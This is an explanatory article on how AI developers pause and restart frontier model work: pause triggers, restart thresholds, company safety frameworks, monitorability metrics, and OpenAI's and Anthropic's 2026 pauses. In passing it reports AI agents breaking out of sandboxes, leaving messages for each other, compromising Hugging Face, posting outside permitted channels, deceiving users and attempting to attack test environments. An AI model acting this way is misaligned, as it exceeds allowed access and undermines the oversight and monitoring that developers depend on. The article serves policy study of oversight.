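# Pausing AI development and consulting outside bodies

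## What it means to pause and consult

Some proposals, company policies and draft laws would have an AI developer stop work on a model it judges especially dangerous and take outside advice before continuing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced the question of stopping in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach "Critical", a level of cyberattack skill that the company's safety policy treats as a danger threshold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and let smaller experiments continue while it tightened security. These steps required someone to judge how much evidence was enough, which work to stop and what would have to be true before it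 restarted.

A conditional pause is a halt that covers specified work, begins when a stated condition is met and ends when another is met. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. They usually state their conditions in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

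### Six choices

Any mechanism for pausing has to settle six matters, whether a company writes it or a legislature does.

1. What triggers the stop? The usual candidate is a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping to design a weapon. An accident can serve too, or a danger that turns up in a rival's model. The finding or event that obliges a developer to pause is the stop threshold. OpenAI's evidence about Astra was only preliminary, and a rule that demanded proof would probably have let the training go on.

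2. What stops? A developer can halt the training of a model, its use by the company's own staff, or its release to customers, and can halt any of these without the others. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), would add similar models and the publication of related research, so that nobody else quickly builds the same thing.

3. Who decides? It could be a safety team, the chief executive, the board or a government, and the answer may vary with the size of the halt. For serious security alerts, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity in question if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Holding back the company's largest training run is a decision of another order.

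4. Whom does the developer consult, and how much does the answer count? Consultation comes in two strengths. A developer may ignore advice. Where the rule calls for consent, work cannot continue without it.

5. Who else hears of it? Rivals may be weeks away from the same capability, and a government may need time to prepare. On the other hand, an announcement also tells thieves which model is worth stealing.

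6. What permits a restart? The evidence of safety that a developer must have before resuming is the restart threshold. OpenAI paused again in September 2026, after an AI agent in training found a way onto the live internet. As India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reported, the company undertook to wait until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further by attacking it. A pause with no such condition can end whenever waiting becomes too expensive.

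### Pausing, pacing and holding back

Developers make a model in training runs. A training run is one continuous stretch of either pretraining, in which the model learns from large amounts of data, or later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. The company's staff may then use the model themselves, often before any customer sees it, which is called internal use. Finally, the company may release the model to the public.

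The order matters because a model can cause problems well before release. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* described an experimental OpenAI model that posted to public code repositories although its instructions limited it to Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and later partly resumed it. The September incident happened at an earlier stage of a model's development, during training.

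Withholding a finished product is therefore a narrower measure than a pause. OpenAI also did this when it cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well a model follows what people want of it) and deceived users more. The cancellation kept the model from customers but did not by itself prevent OpenAI's staff from using it or training its successor. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who also runs an AI developer, thought research was unlikely to slow but accepted that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would not prevent accidents like the two just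 described, since both involved models that customers could not access.

A moratorium goes much further, halting a whole class of work regardless of what any single test has shown. In an interview for Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, contrasted this with a conditional scheme, in which developers run specific tests and pause only if they fail them. Schuett explained that the length of such a pause is not arbitrary, and that there may be many pauses over the years as more dangerous systems are discovered.

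A plan to pause only when tests find dangerous capabilities depends on those tests. Schuett conceded that good evaluations did not exist for every dangerous capability, and said this was probably the main obstacle to the plan. A moratorium avoids this weakness because it also stops dangerous models that the tests would have missed, but it stops all the harmless ones too. Which approach people prefer depends a good deal on how much they trust the tests and how much would be lost in a needless halt.

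Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without a full halt. It does not depend on finding a particular model dangerous. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and said explicitly that training would continue. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. He argued that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, should confirm that they have done so.

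Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits were great, and that safe development was possible. Amodei added in passing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That remark amounts to a very loose conditional pause, since it makes the company's own belief the trigger and leaves almost everything else unspecified.

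### How the idea developed

Scientists have paused their own work before, as when geneticists halted some of their experiments in 1974. An early version of the idea in AI appears in the charter that OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, adopted in 2018. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

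The clause is thin when measured against the six choices. A rival's approaching success would trigger it, but a danger in OpenAI's own model would not. The charter does not specify who would judge the rival's chances or values. The work would also continue, because OpenAI would help the other project finish it. The promise did offer a way out of the race, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited it as one of the features that kept the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

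The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 contain no such promise, as Desmarais noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026). Instead, they describe something closer to pausing and consulting. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI expects periods in which it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to make sure that they have solved serious safety problems well enough "before proceeding further with our work". Here, at least, the danger is the reason for stopping, and outsiders have a part in the decision. But Altman described an expectation, which is less binding than a commitment, and he named no trigger.

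Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI laboratory DeepMind, had been more specific about the consulting. In a March 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to hit pause at some point. "Potentially," Hassabis replied. He expected a "gray zone" some way short of AGI, and thought one sign of it might be an AI that produced a sound new scientific theory or found its own problem to solve. He thought it might then be best "to pause the pushing of the performance of these systems" so that researchers could analyse them in minute detail and perhaps prove their limits mathematically. Hassabis wanted the world's best scientists to work on this, and compared the group to the Avengers. He had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that the task was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis.

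When readers discussed the interview on LessWrong, an internet forum, one asked whether Hassabis meant a pause by every developer or by DeepMind alone, and why the great minds should wait for the gray zone if AGI might be less than a decade away. Another doubted that Google, DeepMind's owner, would respect any internal safety committee once large sums were at stake. The question of who must pause has proved harder to answer than the question of when, because rivals can overtake a laboratory that pauses alone.

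A year later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, extended the demand to all AI laboratories. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside experts, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

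The institute used the word "moratorium" only for a pause imposed by governments, but the pause it asked of the laboratories was also a moratorium, because it did not depend on a model first failing a test. The standard it wanted for the protocols is close to a restart threshold, though the letter did not require laboratories to meet it before resuming.

The six-month pause did not happen, and few early signatories seem to have expected it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 people, nearly all early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Some wanted to give companies cover for being cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators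 or the public. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is evidence against treating each of the tens of thousands of signatures as a vote for a pause.

Amodei objected in 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have given researchers little to study. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The objection is fair for laboratory research but weaker against the rest of the institute's programme, which included new regulators, outside audits and the tracking of large computing facilities, none of which needed a more capable model to begin.

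A month after the letter, a survey put the conditional version to a friendlier audience. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and nonprofits to judge 50 statements about what AGI laboratories should do, and 51 replied. One statement, quoted in their *New Survey* (2023), was that laboratories "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Forty-seven of the 51 (92%) agreed, 38 of them strongly. Alaga and Schuett later gave the share who agreed as 93%.

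Company staff, who would have to do the pausing, supported the statement less than other groups did. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average was 1.36, compared with 1.91 for both academics and people from civil society. With so few respondents, the gap could be due to chance. The researchers also suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement with all the statements. In this case, people can accept a pause for "sufficiently" dangerous capabilities while disagreeing about which ones those are. The statement also doesn't specify who decides, whom they consult or when work resumes.

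The least popular of the 50 statements in Schuett and colleagues' survey was that laboratories should notify one another before deploying powerful models, with only 16 of the 38 who answered it agreeing. Yet 49 of 51 agreed that laboratories should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and to each other. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, but the pattern suggests that experts minded sharing release plans more than sharing warnings. Treating internal use as carefully as release ranked 45th in average support, though this precaution looks much more important after the incidents of 2026.

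These were all opinions about what developers should do. In 2026 developers did pause, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays from the security work that accompanied its pause.

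## Setting the conditions for stopping and restarting

In May 2024, at a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul, 16 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a common set of safety commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework setting the thresholds above which it would treat risks as intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. These commitments are the closest thing to a common origin for the companies' promises to stop, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023. Each company was left to set its own thresholds, choose its own tests and judge its own results.

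### The promises and their revision

Anthropic made the earliest promise to pause, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It built the policy around AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer quoted that sentence in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, after the company had dropped it.

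For two years Anthropic loosened its tests but kept its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was still far from the danger level. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the commitment on training and deployment.

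Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Anthropic now publishes the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

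The version in force since July 2026 therefore no longer contains the original promise. It requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic judges able to replace its researchers or to speed up AI progress dramatically. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That duty lapses once Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

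Those two cases leave out the one Anthropic thought likely, in which rivals are close behind and some of them are careless. In that case, the company has said only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Whether Anthropic must stop depends on how far ahead it is and how safe its rivals are, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for work to continue. If their case depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. The board can also amend the policy after consulting the trust.

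OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to a fixed rule. It defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership may approve or reject.

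In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that time, welcomed the framework but warned that its Critical thresholds looked too high and that it would work only if people honoured its spirit.

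Under Google DeepMind's first framework, published days before the Seoul summit, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would either put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols. In February 2025 it left an internal governance body to judge whether safeguards were adequate, and added that its own adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. Meta's framework, published the same month, committed it to stop developing a model if senior managers judged that the risk was critical and the company could not make the model safer. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model might no longer qualify once a rival had released something equally capable. All four companies had made their restraint depend partly on what others did.

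### Astra, and Anthropic's different answer

OpenAI's rule had its first serious test on 7 August 2026, when the company announced after preliminary tests that it could not rule out that its Astra model was at the Critical level for cyberattack. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development, as its framework required, and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

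OpenAI did not reach a firm conclusion until 1 September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The score was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser that had only opened a web file, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

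OpenAI gained 25 days by acting on a threshold of "cannot rule out". It risked stopping unnecessarily, but in this case the suspicion was correct.

Anthropic published a 186-page report on its own risks a week after OpenAI's first announcement. The summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using the system heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Yet Anthropic considered a pause unnecessary as long as it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

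OpenAI asked whether a model had reached a certain level of skill, which had consequences under its framework, while Anthropic asked whether enough risk remained after safeguards to justify stopping. Anthropic's policy lists four capability thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattack. Anthropic could have developed a model exactly like Astra without crossing any of them, so its decision to continue is not evidence that its models were safer.

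Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards was also open to challenge. Safeguards can make a pause unnecessary only if they are switched on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and another in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic could fairly reply that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards on purpose. A disclosure in the August report is harder to answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had failed to cover the contractors' chats for eleven months.

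### Tests, incidents and missing evidence

A capability test ties the decision to stop directly to the danger, can be published in advance, and can give warning before anyone is harmed. Its main weakness is that strong models reach the maximum score. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, so the test could no longer measure how good the model was, and Anthropic's tests of automated research have also reached their ceiling. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies justify releasing models partly by citing tests that put an upper limit on the estimated risk. A test that every new model passes can no longer set that limit. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, had already warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that policies gave them.

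A threshold can also be too vague to trigger a halt. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a "generational" improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defined a generation or said how many months it meant, and that no outsider checked the result for GPT-5.5. It proposes instead a halt when an independent body finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. People could then at least agree on whether the condition had been met.

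Pausing in response to an incident requires no such forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their enclosure and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately suspended some of its research computing, as it recounts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A real break-in is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test. The drawback is that the damage comes before the pause, and the developer may get no second chance after the worst harms.

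It can also be hard to tell from an incident what should stop. Astra played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but shared some of the weaknesses of the environment in which it happened. An incident can trigger a pause only if somebody notices it. Anthropic's missing filters went unnoticed for most of a year, and before July, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring uses an estimated 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

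The third kind of trigger reverses the burden of proof. Work stops unless the developer can show that the model is safe, so a danger that nobody thought to test for counts against the developer. OpenAI moved in this direction in August, when it began to demand stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" at each threshold that they have the risk under control.

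It is hard to decide what makes an argument strong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop in response, because its own executives judge whether its case is adequate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The complaint has force, but it applies more to the choice of judge than to the trigger for stopping. The same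 demand for evidence would be much stricter if someone else decided whether the developer had met it.

### Measuring capability as a whole

A developer could instead tie the stop to a model's general capability, without waiting to learn which dangers it brings. Anthropic already has a threshold of this type. It will regard AI progress as dramatically accelerated if overall capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

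This definition has proved awkward to apply. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026. In August, its models' progress was speeding up, but the pace had not doubled, according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post on the report. On 5 November, after an investigation inside the company, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic did not immediately agree or disagree. One of its founders promised a report on where the company stood, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried in full. METR's range is wide enough to defend either answer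 on whether the threshold has been crossed, and the answer affects whether Anthropic's remaining duties to delay can apply.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a simpler number on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a document that the model has not seen, splits it into N tokens (words or parts of words), and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

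log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability given to each actual token)

A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. OpenAI's figures come from its own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, which is equivalent to 2.1 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he did not know what they would be.

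He suggested that developers agree not to pass a certain perplexity score until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One advantage is that developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, before there is a finished assistant to test. It also provides a warning about unknown abilities, which no test for a particular danger can do.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added on 30 November that the condition for passing the first limit should be monitorability. They explained in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable. Developers currently rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which a second model can check for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued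 that checking the chain of thought can work far better than watching a model's actions and answers alone.

Monitorability can already be scored. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released test data and code for g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent ones that it correctly clears. A monitor that always raised the alarm would score zero because it would clear no innocent cases. Developers could write a minimum score into a restart threshold, but OpenAI has not proposed one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, noted that the milestone, how to measure it and who would verify it all remain open. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki named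 no first limit and no date.

Pachocki admitted four problems with perplexity itself. Companies train and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest achievable score, since some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in score could mean a large improvement in ability.

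Microsoft has shown a partial solution to the comparison problem. It ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported an error of 0.819 per token, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two companies' figures were comparable because both split text into tokens the same way. For companies that split text differently, Microsoft suggested measuring the error per byte instead.

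The neglect of later training is more serious. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised it in his reply of 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, gives Anthropic's own scores. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, reports his comparison of perplexity with a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same log-perplexity, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a better log-perplexity, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3. A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

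The pattern extended beyond a few models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Perplexity would have missed much of that change. Kaplan also feared that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards even more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He preferred to combine several measures, including general capability scores for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors.

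Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Perplexity seems useful as an early warning that developers should investigate further. If it were the only limit, developers could still improve models by the method that produced the largest gains between 2023 and 2025.

### How much a failed test proves

Every one of these triggers will sometimes be wrong, and a designer can work out in advance what the errors imply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of new models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 2,000 models, the results would be:

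| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

Of the 185 flagged models, only 90 (about 49%) are dangerous, even though the test sounds accurate. This is because harmless models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Of the 1,815 models that pass, 10 (about 0.6%) are dangerous.

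A flagged model has a roughly even chance of being dangerous, which is a very good reason to stop work on it for a fortnight but a poor reason to abandon it. Stopping all 185 flagged models means 90 useful stops and 95 needless ones. That is worthwhile if letting a dangerous model continue does slightly more harm than a needless stop (95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06 times as much). Stopping the models that passed as well, as a moratorium would, would add 1,805 needless stops to catch 10 more dangerous models. Those extra stops are worthwhile only if letting a dangerous model continue does about 180 times as much harm as a needless stop, which might be true of a catastrophe. The length of the stop matters so much because a short one limits the harm of a false alarm, which lets the developer set a sensitive trigger.

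The initial stop should therefore be automatic. If managers must first decide whether the flag is genuine, work will continue while they argue over a flag that is about as likely to be false as genuine. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts rightly makes a pause the default when there is doubt. A review can then separate genuine flags from false ones, which the test could not do, through new tests, expert attacks on the model and an examination of how it got its results. The Astra investigation was a review of this kind.

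Restarting calls for stronger evidence than stopping did. A rule that let work resume after one passed retest would in effect ignore the original warning. If the flagged models took a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, nine of the 90 dangerous models would pass, along with about 90 of the 95 harmless ones. A model that passed the retest would then have about a 9% chance of being dangerous, some 16 times higher than for a model that passed the first time. A second clean retest would lower the chance to about 1%, and it would take a third to get below the 0.6% for models that were never flagged.

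Even three passes would prove less than this if the tests all missed the same problem, or if the developer had trained the model on the failures they check for. The evidence for a restart should come from tests of a different kind, preferably ones the model's trainers have not seen. For example, OpenAI's work on Astra included tests that drew on the Hugging Face break-in. They gave models extremely hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

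A result like that is more reassuring when it comes from more attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, no failures in 100 independent attempts is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Lowering that limit to about 0.3% would take 1,000 attempts without a failure. A restart threshold should therefore include both the number of attempts the developer must make and the score it must reach. OpenAI published neither figure in August. It announced on the 18th that its largest training run would wait for more evidence of alignment, and restarted the run on the 28th after putting in place security and safety requirements that it had written itself.

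The error rates will also change. If 20% of models were dangerous instead of 5%, about 2.6% of those that passed the same test would be dangerous. The figure would be about the same if 5% of models were still dangerous but the test caught only half of them, which could happen as models get better at recognising tests. Pachocki expects this improvement as perplexity falls. A developer that kept the same pass mark for each generation of models would then be accepting more risk each time without having decided to.

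## Carrying out a pause: the cases of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI halted training twice, while Anthropic paused some of its training once and then postponed the start of its next large run.

| | OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A break-in by its own models, then evidence that Astra might be Critical | A research model reached the internet from a closed environment | Two incidents, one of them in a British government test | No incident; Anthropic raised its own standard |
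| Who ordered it | The company, partly under its framework | The company | The company | The company |
| What stopped | Some internal model use, reinforcement learning on the newest models, the largest planned run | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Some training of unreleased models | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, customer products | Attack tests on the repaired systems | Other training | Smaller-scale research, existing products |
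| How long | Two weeks for reinforcement learning; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | Several weeks | At least six weeks for pretraining; no end date for releases |
| Basis for restarting | New isolation and monitoring rules | Repairs and attack tests | New security controls | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress; better misuse filters |

No government ordered any of these halts. OpenAI told the US administration in August that it would delay Astra's release, but a White House official told Axios that the company had done so voluntarily. OpenAI and Amodei both attributed the decisions to "we", so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety team, an executive or the board gave the order.

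### The Hugging Face incident and the summer pause

OpenAI's summer pause followed a break-in that its own models carried out during a security test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May. AI agents in several training runs had found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had enabled, and an internal team saw signs of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. The security team closed one route, rebuilt the service and let cyber testing resume, but by 8 July the agents were online again. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July.

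OpenAI had already stopped and restarted once, and the restart had failed. The leaders handling the outage did not know how important another team's observations were, so they repaired the service without realising that agents were cooperating across separate tests. OpenAI has since promised to write clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules would be more useful if they also required whoever approves a restart to ask other teams what they have seen.

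The response after 20 July was much broader. OpenAI halted inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the internal research model chiefly responsible. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume. In late July it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run.

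Evidence about Astra's cyber skills arrived on 7 August and led to stricter security rules for any work involving Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related jobs were still waiting to meet those rules on 18 August, after the two-week stop had ended. The largest planned run was also still on hold, but smaller-scale training and testing continued. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI said it had not paused all research, all training or any customer product.

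Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and reported that the company denied its new safeguards were "a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause was harder for outsiders to judge because it had two triggers. OpenAI's framework covered the evidence about Astra, but the company had not published a condition for resuming work after a break-in, and it restarted the largest run on 28 August under rules written during the pause.

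### The September halt

OpenAI paused training again just over three weeks later. On Sunday 20 September, an internal research model working on an information-search task contacted a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) noted that this was the first such escape the company had reported since tightening its security in August, and concluded that those measures had been insufficient.

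This time OpenAI stopped much more, halting training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI would never resume training the model responsible. It planned to replace it with a fresh run that included more alignment work, presumably because repairing the network would not remove whatever the model had learned. OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September and promised to resume only after a confirmed repair and further attack tests. It told the Associated Press that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed, in a report KQED carried as *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

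OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but did not tell the public until 23 October. A developer may have good security reasons to delay announcing a halt, but these hardly apply to a restart, when the repairs should already be in place.

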